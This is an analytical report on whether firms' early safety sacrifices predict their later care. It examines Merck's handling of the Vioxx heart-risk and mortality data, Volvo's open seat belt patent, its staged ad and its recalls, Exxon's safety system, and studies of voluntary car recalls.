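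Heart attacks, however, were more common on Vioxx, with 20 compared with 4 on naproxen. The Vioxx group had 16 more heart attacks and 21 fewer of the most serious stomach events. The published paper gave the heart attacks only as percentages and reversed the comparison, giving naproxen a relative risk of 0.2. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, argues that this obscured a nearly fivefold increase on Vioxx, because the paper had reported the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen.

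Merck argued that naproxen prevented heart attacks and Vioxx did not cause them. This was plausible because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot. But to explain a fivefold difference by itself, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. With so few heart attacks, the true ratio was uncertain, and at the bottom of its 95 percent confidence interval (1.68), naproxen would have needed to prevent only about 40 percent. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. An FDA reviewer whom Berman quotes noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's theory.

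The paper also left out three of the 20 heart attacks. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the journal that had published the paper, reported the omission in *Expression of Concern*. They cited a memo obtained in the Vioxx litigation, which showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before submission.

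Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after a preset cut-off date, according to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. It also said it had told the FDA about them in 2000, ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* reports. This fairly answers the charge that Merck hid the cases from everyone, but the trial counted stomach events for about a month longer than heart attacks. The omission changed the relative risk only from 5.00 to 4.25, so it probably misled doctors less than the naproxen theory did.

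### How Merck sold the drug

Merck assigned more than 3,000 sales representatives to promote Vioxx to doctors. Congress later obtained over 20,000 pages of the company's documents. Before a hearing, Henry Waxman summarised them for fellow Democrats in a memo, *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005). He was a critic of the drug industry, but the memo quotes the documents at length.

In April 2000, a month after announcing the VIGOR results, Merck gave its representatives a "Cardiovascular Card" to show doctors. According to the card, patients on Vioxx were eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on older painkillers. Merck took the figures from trials it ran before the drug's approval, which were mostly small or short and used lower doses. Merck left VIGOR off the card. An FDA reviewer told Waxman's staff that it would be "ridiculous" to present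 such comparisons to doctors.

In February 2001 an FDA advisory committee concluded that doctors should hear about the excess of heart attacks. The next day Merck told its sales force not to bring up the meeting or VIGOR. If a doctor asked, representatives were to reply that they could not discuss the study because it was not on the drug's label. Waxman points out that the law allowed them to discuss safety evidence missing from a label.

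That May, Merck issued a press release headed "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety of Vioxx", a claim the FDA later called "simply incomprehensible". The label did not mention the heart findings until April 2002, when it described their significance as unknown. Sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003.

Waxman had no comparable documents from Merck's competitors and did not claim that Merck behaved worse than they did. The evidence is therefore stronger on how Merck treated this hazard than on whether Merck was unusual in its industry.

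### The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. These trials compared the drug with a placebo, so nobody could attribute a difference in deaths to naproxen. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from the litigation to compare what Merck knew with what it told the FDA. Kronmal had worked for a lawyer suing Merck.

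On 8 April 2001 a Merck statistician reported 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx in two trials and 12 among those assigned to placebo. After adjustment for age and sex, Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of death. The analysis was by intention to treat, so it counted patients in their original group even if they had stopped taking the drug.

In July Merck sent the FDA different figures, with 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, and concluded that they showed no specific increase in risk. Those figures apparently left out many deaths after patients had stopped treatment. Excluding such deaths can be legitimate, but it can miss harm if patients stop taking a drug because it is making them ill. Merck did not give the FDA the intention-to-treat data until 2003.

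The FDA was uneasy even about the milder figures, and in December 2001 it asked whether the trials' safety board knew about the deaths. Merck answered that the larger trial, which was still running, had no such board, and that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The trial continued for about two more years. A further 20 patients died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group.

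Other documents concern who wrote the scientific papers. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a paper's first author, writing on another Vioxx trial called ADVANTAGE, said "the initial paper was written at Merck" and then sent to him for editing. The published results omitted some deaths. A 2008 article in the medical journal *JAMA* alleged that such ghostwriting was widespread in Merck's work on Vioxx. A reviewer for The Rheumatologist searched the same documents and confirmed some examples, but found that the article had implicated at least one researcher based on a document unrelated to Vioxx.

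### The withdrawal

APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial with proper monitoring of heart problems, finally settled the question. It tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and assigned 1,287 patients to Vioxx at an ordinary dose and 1,299 to placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots affected 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. Ten patients died in each group.

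| Trial and events | Vioxx | Comparison group | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR: heart attacks, as published | 17 | 4 (naproxen) | 4.25 |
| VIGOR: all heart attacks | 20 | 4 (naproxen) | 5.00 |
| Alzheimer's trials: deaths, Merck's internal analysis | 34 | 12 (placebo) | 2.99 |
| Alzheimer's trials: deaths, as sent to the FDA | 29 | 17 (placebo) | About 1.7 |
| APPROVe: clotting events | 46 | 26 (placebo) | 1.92 |

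Merck stopped APPROVe on 30 September 2004, on the advice of the trial's outside safety board and its steering committee. It withdrew Vioxx worldwide the same day.

Withdrawing Vioxx was itself a costly voluntary safety action, and much more expensive than the Mectizan gift. Vioxx brought in about a ninth of Merck's revenue and had several years of patent protection left. Merck's shares fell by more than a quarter on the day of the withdrawal. The withdrawal also cast doubt on Arcoxia, the successor Merck was developing, because it belonged to the same class of drug.

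Regulators might well have let Vioxx stay on sale. After VIGOR, the FDA asked only for precautions on the label and did not demand further safety trials, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx's benefits still justified selling it. Pfizer's rival Celebrex remained on the market with a stronger warning. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx therefore seems to have gone further than the law would soon have required, which was not clearly true of DuPont's exit from CFCs.

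But selling Vioxx would have become riskier once APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial, had shown the harm. The trial found 0.72 extra clotting events a year for every 100 patients. About two million people were taking the drug in September 2004, so another year of sales would have meant about 14,400 extra events at that rate. Merck later settled lawsuits for an average of about $97,000 each. If every victim had received that much, the extra year would have added about $1.4 billion in claims.

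That figure is only a rough guide. Many victims would never have sued, and a clear warning would have weakened the cases of those who did, while also driving away many patients. The withdrawal probably still cost Merck money, but much less than $2.5 billion a year. A careless firm could reasonably have either withdrawn the drug or kept selling it with a warning, so the withdrawal is moderate evidence of care, and stronger evidence than the gift.

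### Harm, penalties and Merck's defence

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. Waxman cites research suggesting that Vioxx caused heart attacks, strokes and other serious complications in 88,000 to 140,000 Americans. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths in the United States, while *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* estimates 40,000 to 60,000 deaths.

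*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests that the worldwide total could be 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events, based on multiplying 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients seen in APPROVe. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because patients in APPROVe took Vioxx for well over two years on average, while many ordinary users took it only briefly.

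In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 50,000 lawsuits, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Merck will pay $950M to settle Vioxx investigation*. In 2011 it agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour and pay a $321.6 million fine, the Justice Department (2011) announced. Merck admitted promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use; the plea did not concern heart attacks. The company paid another $628.4 million to settle civil claims, including allegations that its representatives had made misleading statements about the drug's heart safety.

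Merck has consistently denied knowingly putting patients at risk. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, company spokesman Heinley (2006) wrote that Merck's marketing had been balanced and accurate. The company could also point out that it paid for the trials that exposed the danger and withdrew the drug as soon as APPROVe produced a clear result.

The fullest defence of Merck is a report that its board commissioned from John Martin, a former federal judge. Martin's team interviewed 115 people over 20 months, at a cost of about $21 million. It concluded in 2006 that senior managers had "acted with integrity" and had not knowingly endangered patients to protect profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. Pharm Exec's *Merck Did Nothing Wrong, Martin Report Says* notes that the report did blame the sales team.

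Merck was paying for the investigation, and Claims Journal reports that nobody had directly asked the investigators whether they had conflicts of interest. Martin answered suspicions of a whitewash by pointing to the report's size, which shows effort more than independence. The finding about senior managers has some outside support. Fox Business' *Merck to Pay $950 Million to Settle Vioxx Probe* reports that, in the 2011 plea agreement, the government accepted that it had no basis for finding that high-level management took part in the offence. But that offence was promoting the drug for arthritis patients too early, so the concession does not cover what managers knew about the deaths.

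Even if Martin was right about the executives' motives, the sales instructions were company policy. Merck sent them to all field staff responsible for Vioxx, and vice-presidents received a July 2000 memo telling the sales force to "STOP defending Vioxx" and sell its effectiveness. An outsider trying to predict how Merck would treat its customers needed to know what the company would do, whatever its executives believed.

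### Leaders, stakes or kind of action?

Vagelos retired as Merck's leader in 1994, and his successor, Raymond Gilmartin, ran the company from before Vioxx's launch until after its withdrawal. Gilmartin kept the donation going. *The case of ivermectin*, a talk at a WHO workshop in April 2001, mentioned that he had reaffirmed it. That same month, Merck's statistician reported the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials.

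A change of leader therefore cannot fully explain why Merck was generous with Mectizan and evasive about Vioxx at the same time. It may explain part of the contrast, because keeping a famous promise takes less conviction than making it. Vagelos might have handled Vioxx better, but nobody in 1987 could have predicted from the gift how his successor would behave.

The difference in financial stakes fits the record better. The gift cost Merck almost no sales, but being frank about the VIGOR trial would have endangered Vioxx, which was heading for $2.5 billion in annual sales. A company might care enough about patients to accept the first cost but not the second. The gift showed only that Merck would sacrifice at least a little for them.

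Charity and self-restraint also require different things of a firm. Merck's Mectizan donation meant funding a good deed that people would applaud, against a disease the company had not caused. To be careful with Vioxx, it had to look hard for harm in its own product, publish unwelcome results and persuade some customers to stop buying. Managers can be very good at charity and poor at self-restraint, particularly when bonuses depend on sales. Merck's representatives could earn $2,000 each time Vioxx reached certain market shares.

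Merck gave up Vioxx in 2004 despite having so much to lose, so neither high stakes nor the difficulty of self-restraint explains the decision. By then the evidence was much clearer, because APPROVe had ruled out the naproxen theory, and outsiders knew about it. APPROVe and the larger Alzheimer's trial both compared the same dose of Vioxx with a placebo, but only APPROVe had an outside safety board. Merck withdrew the drug after that board recommended stopping the trial. Earlier, when only Merck had the full analysis of the deaths in the Alzheimer's trial, it had let that trial continue and kept selling Vioxx.

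The two trials were an imperfect comparison, because the Alzheimer's patients died of many causes and Merck's scientists may have sincerely believed the difference was due to chance. Still, in 2001 an outsider could have learned more about Merck's likely conduct by finding out who else was checking its safety data than by looking at how much Mectizan it had donated.

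## Did early safety spending predict the later records of Volvo and Exxon?

The Swedish carmaker Volvo gave the design of its three-point seat belt to competitors, who could have paid for it, unlike the patients to whom Merck gave Mectizan. Volvo went on working on crash safety for another six decades under three successive owners, so it looks like a case in which an early sacrifice predicted later care. The oil company Exxon is the other hopeful case, because it rebuilt its safety practices after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 and later abandoned a dangerous well.

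### How the belt works

When a car hits something, it stops suddenly, but the people inside keep moving forward. A belt has to hold them back by passing the force to something strong. In *Safety belt*, the American patent on the design, Bohlin explained why earlier belts with a chest strap and a hip strap did this badly. They put much of the load on the back of the seat, which could bend forward or pull the whole seat loose, and they pressed down on the wearer's spine.

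Nils Bohlin instead anchored the belt to the body of the car at three points, one behind the shoulder and to the side, and two on the floor on either side of the seat. A single strap runs from the shoulder anchor diagonally across the chest, through a loop at the buckle, and back across the hip bones to the floor. It holds both the upper and lower body, and the seat carries none of the load. The wearer can easily adjust the strap's length with a movable pin at its hip end and release the buckle with a simple hand movement.

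Most of these ideas were already known. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), dates the first patent for a vehicle belt to 1903 and notes that racing cars used belts with as many as six points. Bohlin had worked on ejection seats and their harnesses at the aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him. According to Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives*, Volvo gave him an existing prototype, which he "perfected". His belt was both safe and quick to fasten, which was important when no law made anyone wear one.

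### What Volvo gave away

Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on the belt in August 1958 and received the American one in July 1962, although popular accounts sometimes suggest that it never patented the design. Global Fleet's *How do you build a safe car?* (2019), for example, contrasts sharing the invention with "making millions by patenting" it. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes *Car and Driver* magazine's explanation that Volvo took out an "open patent", meaning it would not pursue anyone who copied the belt or charge them royalties. Volvo therefore kept the legal right to charge royalties but chose not to, giving up that income each year that it let rivals use the design for free.

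It is unclear exactly when Volvo made its seat belt design free to use. Volvo dates its anniversaries from 1959, but Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* suggests that the company first fitted the belts to cars for its home market and made the design free around 1963, when every Volvo had them in the front seats. If so, Volvo had the belt largely to itself for about four years.

Volvo's accounts don't include a figure for the royalties it gave up. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so its seat belt patent would have run until July 1979. The United States required seat belts in new vehicles from 1968, so for more than eleven years Volvo could have charged for a way to meet that requirement. Americans bought roughly 10 million new cars a year then. At a hypothetical royalty of $1 a car, Volvo would have collected about $115 million in the United States alone.

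This estimate is probably too high. The patent covered a belt whose chest and hip straps form one continuous loop, so a manufacturer could apparently have avoided paying by fitting two separate straps. Rivals would have accepted a less convenient belt if the royalty had been steep. Still, Volvo could have tried to collect significant royalties.

Volvo also helped bring about the rules that would have made the patent valuable. In 1967 Bohlin presented *A statistical analysis of 28,000 accident cases*, which found that the belt reduced injuries by 40 to 90 percent, depending on crash speed or the type of injury. Lemelson-MIT credits the study with helping to persuade the American government and several others to require such belts. DuPont had also supported rules that favoured its products, but it expected to sell the substitutes at a high price, whereas Volvo had already told its competitors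 that they could have the belt free.

### Did the belt save a million lives?

Volvo says the three-point belt has saved more than a million lives. *Automotive History 101*, by the dealer University Volvo, traces the number to an estimate Volvo made when Bohlin died in 2002. Priceonomics attributes it to a British charity, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents. Volvo Cars was still using the same number in 2019, although another seventeen years of crashes should have raised it considerably. None of these sources explains the calculation.

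A rough check makes the number believable. University Volvo cites a government estimate that seat belts save more than 11,000 lives a year in the United States. At that rate, they would have saved about 440,000 lives there over the four decades to 2002. The rate is too high for the early years, when few people wore belts, but lives saved in other countries would add many more.

That total is for all seat belts, and Volvo's gift accounts for only part of it. Without the gift, manufacturers would have fitted some other belt or paid to use Volvo's. The total also depended on people wearing their belts. DPMA reports that Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and required people to wear them from 1976, but only about 60 percent did so until the government introduced a fine in 1984. The rate then rose above 90 percent.

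The 1967 study needs some caution too, since Volvo was assessing its own product. Older people wore the belt more often than younger people. If they also drove more carefully, the belt would look more effective than it was, but older people are easier to injure, which would make it look less effective. Later experience has left no serious doubt that belts work, but it is uncertain how many more people are alive because Volvo did not charge for this design.

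### Safety as a brand

Volvo's decision to give away its seat belt patent is better evidence about Volvo than the exit from CFCs was about DuPont, because a company interested only in royalties would have charged for the belt. But the gift does not prove that Volvo was indifferent to money. A firm might have given the patent away because it cared about road deaths or because it planned to make its living by selling safety. Priceonomics argues that sharing the design suited Volvo's brand and that the company would have done harm by keeping it to itself.

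This uncertainty matters less for predicting Volvo's behavior than it did for DuPont's, because both kinds of firm have a reason to keep making cars that protect people in crashes. A safety brand works as a commitment because the company has more to lose from a lapse than its rivals do, and it knows this when it decides what to spend.

The inequality that Shapira and Zingales applied to DuPont's incinerator can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million. A carmaker that would lose $100 million if customers discovered it had skipped the safeguard should buy it, on financial grounds, only if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. A carmaker that has built its brand on safety might lose $400 million, so it should buy the safeguard if the chance is above 5 percent. The second carmaker behaves more carefully even if its managers care no more about their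 customers.

Crashes also happen in public. Regulators test cars, insurers count claims and injured drivers hire lawyers, so a carmaker cannot expect a weak design to stay hidden for half a century, as the dangers of PFOA did.

Volvo's later work on crash safety fits this account. It made head restraints standard in 1970, after its president's wife, a physiotherapist, noticed how many of her patients had neck injuries. In the 1980s its crash data showed too many injuries from side impacts, and in the 1990s it introduced side airbags and inflatable curtains. In 1998 it added a seat that protects against whiplash. Volvo Cars says it designed some of these features from its own data rather than to pass a regulatory test.

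Ford bought the Volvo Group's car business in 1999 and sold it to the Chinese carmaker Geely in 2010. The people who gave away the patent had left long before, but each new owner had paid for a brand that would be worth much less if the cars became dangerous. This is probably why the changes of owner weakened the forecast less than the change of leaders may have at Johnson and Johnson.

In 2019 Volvo opened an online library of its safety research, drawn from accidents involving more than 40,000 cars and 70,000 people. It was meant partly to show that women are more likely than men to suffer some injuries, such as whiplash. The library resembles the patent gift, but Volvo had used much of the research for years before sharing it. A spokesperson also told Global Fleet that the company would "always keep a competitive advantage" and would not release every innovation immediately.

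These accounts come mostly from Volvo, and they cannot show whether people are safer in a Volvo than in a similar car. Insurers' figures are a better test, but buyers who choose a car for its safety may also drive more cautiously, so a low rate of deaths or claims could reflect the drivers as much as the car. A fair comparison would need cars of similar size and price with similar drivers.

### The rigged crush test

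A reputation for safety also gives a company a reason to exaggerate. In October 1990 Volvo's American subsidiary began showing a television commercial in which a pickup truck with enormous tyres drove over a row of cars and crushed all except a Volvo estate. Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990) reports that the film-makers used three Volvos with roofs reinforced by wood and later by steel, and removed the pillars that supported the roofs of the other cars.

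The Texas attorney general sued after receiving a tip. Volvo withdrew the advertisements, paid the state $316,250 for its investigation, and published paid apologies in 21 newspapers. It said it had learned of the alterations only about a week earlier and that its advertising agency and the production company were responsible. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Agency Steps Down Over Ad Flap* (1990), the agency denied approving the changes but gave up the $40-million-a-year account.

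The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, then fined Volvo and its advertising agency $150,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return*. Volvo's two payments together were little more than 1 percent of the annual advertising account, and the embarrassment seems to have mattered more. When Volvo filmed its next crash commercial, crew members signed statements that they had used no tricks, and two employees of the Los Angeles Dodgers baseball team checked the cars' speed with radar guns.

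Volvo said the commercial recreated a real event in Vermont in 1988. The Autopian's *Crushing a reputation* argues that an unaltered Volvo would still have done much better than most of the cars beside it. If so, Volvo's agents faked a test that the company could more or less have passed. The episode is poor evidence that Volvos were unsafe, but it shows that Volvo's concern for its reputation did not make its safety claims reliable. The sequel was honest but still selective. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, pointed out that it showed a crash at 30 mph when most government tests used 35 mph, and a rear collision when side crashes killed three times as many people.

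### The speed cap

In 2019 Volvo Cars announced that it would limit all its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph), which no law required. When the cap took effect in 2020, the company said it was prepared to lose potential customers over it, but its own staff gave reasons to think that the cap cost very little.

Björn Annwall, a senior Volvo executive, told Global Fleet that he did not expect the company's 180 km/h speed cap to drive many buyers elsewhere. He also expected electric cars to make such a limit normal, since driving them very fast drains the battery. A colleague said that there was no scientific basis for choosing 180 km/h, and that the cap allowed Volvo to use lighter parts. In Autocar's *The logic behind Volvo's 112mph speed limit*, Malin Ekholm, head of Volvo's safety centre, conceded that the cap would not end speeding and said that the company "wanted to do something to show we're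 serious". The cap is above the legal limit almost everywhere except on parts of Germany's motorways.

The cap is much weaker evidence than the patent, because a careless firm with few fast drivers among its customers could also have introduced a cap.

Volvo Cars announced the cap as a step towards its goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo by 2020. That year, the company was still describing a "remaining gap" to zero. The goal had encouraged people to think well of Volvo for years, and the company faced no penalty for missing it comparable to the one for the rigged commercial.

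### Volvo's recalls since 2020

Volvo has recalled a large number of cars in recent years, for faults in both its old speciality and newer technology.

| Date | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 2,183,701 | A steel cable attached to the front seat belts could weaken |
| June 2025 | 11,469 | New software could disable the brakes on a long descent |
| February 2026 | 40,323 | Batteries in the electric EX30 could overheat |
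| June 2026 | About 64,000 | Batteries in XC40 plug-in hybrids could overheat while charging |
| October 2026 | 234,000 | Cushions on the EX30's front head restraints could come loose in a hard crash |

The 2020 recall was Volvo's largest ever, according to Reuters' *Geely's Volvo announces its biggest ever recall over seat belt cable*. It concerned the seat belt, the device for which the company is most famous, and some of the cars were fourteen years old. A spokesman told Consumer Reports that Volvo had found through its own research that drivers could move the belt in a way that gradually wore down the cable. The Local's *Volvo recalls more than 2 million cars over seat belt concerns* (2020) reports that the company knew of no injuries.

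American law requires a carmaker to recall cars once it knows of a safety defect, so Volvo's recall was not fully voluntary. The company had more choice about whether to look for the fault. Volvo says it found a danger that outsiders had not noticed, and it told more than two million owners about it. McNeil's managers, by contrast, sent contractors to buy up faulty Motrin in secret. The recall is the best evidence in Volvo's later record that its care extended to a hidden hazard, but it rests on Volvo's own account of how it found the fault.

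The 2025 case reflects less well on Volvo. Software it had sent out to repair faulty rear-view cameras created a much worse problem. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, warned that drivers who coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds in certain modes might lose their brakes entirely. One serious incident had already been caught on video. Volvo issued another update, and NHTSA (2026) recorded that 11,387 of the 11,469 cars had received it by April 2026.

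The EX30's battery problem shows how much a lapse can damage a safety brand. From December 2025, Volvo told owners in more than a dozen countries to park away from buildings and charge their cars to no more than 70 percent. In February it recalled the cars to replace battery modules. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026) estimated that the new modules would cost about $195 million, or $4,800 a car, which Volvo called speculative. Volvo's shares fell 4 percent. Andy Palmer, a former Nissan executive, said Volvo could not risk a safety problem because it "strikes at the heart of their brand".

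A joint venture backed by Geely had made the batteries. Volvo would not have learned much about faults inside a battery cell from decades of studying crashes. Other carmakers have had the same trouble, including General Motors, which spent $2 billion on a similar recall of its Chevrolet Bolt. When Volvo recalled the hybrids in June, it advised owners not to charge them until a workshop had checked the battery, according to B.T.'s *Volvo tilbagekalder 1302 hybridbiler i Danmark* (2026).

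The October recall, however, involved head restraints, which Volvo had been fitting for more than half a century, so new technology does not explain it. Volvo found that the cushions on 234,000 EX30s might detach. B.T.'s *Volvo tilbagekalder 234.000 biler på grund af fejl på nakkestøtter* (2026) reports that Volvo had heard of no injuries and described the recall as proactive. A recall can be a sign of careless design, an honest manufacturer, or often both, so these cases alone cannot establish whether Volvo has become less careful. They do show that even its traditional safety features can have faults, despite its expertise.

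### Exxon after the *Valdez*

Exxon began from a much worse position than Volvo. In March 1989 its tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. In the early 1990s the company introduced its Operations Integrity Management System, a single set of requirements for all its sites, covering tasks such as assessing risks, maintaining equipment, supervising contractors and investigating accidents. Exxon checks its sites against these requirements.

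Only part of Exxon's safety effort was voluntary. Congress tightened the law on oil spills in 1990, and in 1992 federal regulators made refineries and chemical plants adopt many of the same practices. Exxon applied its system more widely than those rules required, but it also faced enormous claims for one spill and had a strong financial interest in avoiding another.

The case most often cited in Exxon's favour came in 2006, when the company, by then ExxonMobil, was drilling an extremely deep exploratory well called Blackbeard in the Gulf of Mexico. It abandoned the well short of the target because of the pressure and heat, despite having spent a great deal on it. A smaller company, McMoRan, later drilled deeper at the same site without a blowout.

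The money ExxonMobil had already spent is a poor measure of its sacrifice, because the company could not recover it by drilling on. By stopping, it gave up the chance of finding oil but avoided a small chance of a catastrophe that might have cost far more, as BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster showed in the same waters four years later. Stopping could therefore have been the profitable decision. It was still informative, because managers under pressure to justify an expensive well are often tempted to continue, and McMoRan's decision shows that the danger did not deter everyone.

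ExxonMobil has not had another spill on the scale of the *Exxon Valdez*. It has had smaller failures, including pipeline leaks into the Yellowstone River in 2011 and an Arkansas suburb in 2013, and an explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California, in 2015. These accidents cannot show whether it was safer than its peers. That comparison would require rates of injury per hour worked and of oil spilled per barrel handled, measured the same way at each company over the same years.

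Exxon's conduct on climate change was very different. Its scientists had been modelling global warming since the late 1970s, and Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in the journal *Science* in 2023 that most of their forecasts had been accurate. Yet in 1997, when the new safety system was well established, chief executive Lee Raymond publicly questioned whether the world was warming and argued against rapid cuts in fossil fuel use. ExxonMobil denies misleading the public and says its critics have quoted its documents selectively.

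Exxon's safety system could not have predicted how the company would handle the harm from burning its oil. The system gave managers procedures for preventing spills, fires and injuries, all of which interrupt production and cost the company money. It did not require them to ask whether the oil itself was dangerous. Exxon's business depended on customers burning the oil, and the harm fell mostly on people outside the company.

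Volvo's early commitment to safety predicted its later work on crashes fairly well, because the company had engineers, data and a brand that depended on the results. It predicted less well whether an advertisement would be honest or a supplier's battery would be good. Exxon's record shows a similar but sharper difference. For both companies, the useful evidence was what they built and kept paying for after the first commitment, and it was strongest for the hazard they were trying to control.

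## Do firms that recall products voluntarily have fewer failures afterwards?

A single recall, such as Volvo's over its seat-belt cable, rarely shows whether a company is careful or careless. But carmakers have issued thousands of recalls since the 1960s, so researchers can compare the number of failures that followed voluntary recalls with the number that followed recalls prompted by a regulator.

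### What "voluntary" means in law

The road-safety regulator NHTSA can order a carmaker to recall vehicles, but GAO's *NHTSA Has Options to Improve the Safety Defect Recall Process* (2011) reports that the agency had done so only seven times in its history, all before 2000. Every safety-defect recall of passenger vehicles since then had been legally voluntary.

NHTSA therefore makes a finer distinction between "influenced" recalls, which follow one of the agency's own investigations, and "uninfluenced" recalls, which do not. Most recalls are uninfluenced. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Shi, 2022) counts 2,501 recalls by 22 carmakers between June 2009 and December 2020, of which 379, or 15 percent, came after NHTSA had opened an investigation.

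Even an uninfluenced recall is only partly a free choice, as Volvo's was. The company can decide how hard to look for a defect and how soon to admit finding one, but not whether to act on it. Sorting recalls by whether NHTSA had opened an investigation also produces odd results. For example, Honda's 2019 and 2020 recalls of cars with Takata airbags count as voluntary, although those airbags had been widely known to be dangerous for years.

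The FDA can order recalls of medical devices and, since 2011, of food, but not of most drugs, so the withdrawals of Tylenol capsules and Vioxx were legally voluntary. The Consumer Product Safety Commission negotiates toy recalls with companies and calls all of them voluntary, as Bapuji, Crossan and Hora explain in *Is recalling good*. Researchers therefore have no mandated recalls of toys or most drugs to compare with voluntary ones.

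Firms and regulators also disagree about what counts as a recall. In 2021 Tesla changed its Autopilot software to address a defect but did not notify NHTSA, which said that the law required a recall. The FDA has separate terms, such as "correction" and "market withdrawal", for similar events. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) argues that such gaps in the law have biased research findings. A company that repairs its products without calling the repair a recall will seem to have a cleaner record than its rivals.

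### Learning from chosen and forced recalls

The most direct test is Haunschild and Rhee's *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004). They studied all recalls between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States, and asked whether firms learn more from voluntary recalls or from those a regulator orders. Existing theories supported both answers. Managers who act voluntarily may be more committed to finding the cause, while managers under orders may become defensive and do the minimum. But an order may also make a complacent firm look harder.

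Haunschild and Rhee borrowed their method from research on learning curves, which usually show that a factory's unit cost falls as its total output grows. If carmakers learn from recalls in the same way, their recall rate should fall as they gain experience with recalls. They estimated this effect separately for voluntary and involuntary recalls.

"The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning" (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) found that carmakers' voluntary recalls reduced later involuntary recalls more than mandated ones did. It attributes at least part of the gap to shallower learning after involuntary recalls. The effect of recalling voluntarily also differed between generalist carmakers, which sell a wide range of cars, and specialists, which sell a narrow one, so the average result may not apply to a particular company.

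Interviews with carmakers make the explanation plausible. In *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors* (Rhee, 2009), managers at Buick, Ford, Hyundai and Toyota agreed that almost every carmaker has the money and skill to prevent recalls. A Toyota manager blamed recalls on "carelessness or inappropriate resource allocation". A Ford manager said the company fought some recalls in court because it did not admit its mistakes, and a firm that denies a fault is unlikely to search hard for its cause.

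The weak point of Haunschild and Rhee's study is its outcome measure, later involuntary recalls. They had good reason to choose it, because counting all recalls would penalise firms for finding their own faults. But involuntary recalls can fall either because a firm builds fewer faulty cars or because it catches more of its faults before the regulator does. The invented figures below assume that the regulator finds a quarter of the defects that a carmaker misses.

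| | Careful maker | Careless maker | Careless maker after improving its detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Voluntary recalls | 16 | 12 | 32 |
| Involuntary recalls | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| **Total recalls** | **17** | **19** | **34** |
| Defects that nobody finds | 3 | 21 | 6 |

The careful and careless makers have almost the same number of recalls, although the careless one leaves seven times as many defects on the road. When the careless maker improves its detection, its involuntary recalls fall from 7 to 2 and its customers are much safer. An observer interested in the firm's conduct should welcome the change, but it would be wrong to conclude that the firm has fewer failures, because its cars are as badly made as before.

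### Later reliability and injuries

A better test would use outcomes that don't depend on anyone's decision to issue a recall. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, came closer to this with data on 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011. They measured reliability with a survey of problems buyers reported in their first 90 days of ownership, and they counted injuries attributed to vehicle faults rather than to the driver.

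The analysis compared changes within each make over time. When a make recalled more cars in one year, its cars tended to be more reliable the next year and to have fewer injuries and recalls the year after that. The survey covered all of a make's new models, including those it had not recalled, so the improvement seems to have come from more than replacing the faulty part.

The effects were small for the size of the recalls. Kalaignanam and colleagues calculated what would follow if a make recalled one standard deviation more cars. In their data that is about four times a make's annual sales, or 1.9 million cars for a make of average size. Injuries would fall by about 4 to 7 per million cars sold, from an average of 70, a drop of 6 to 10 percent. The make would have 0.3 to 0.4 fewer recalls a year, from an average of 7.3, a drop of 4 to 6 percent.

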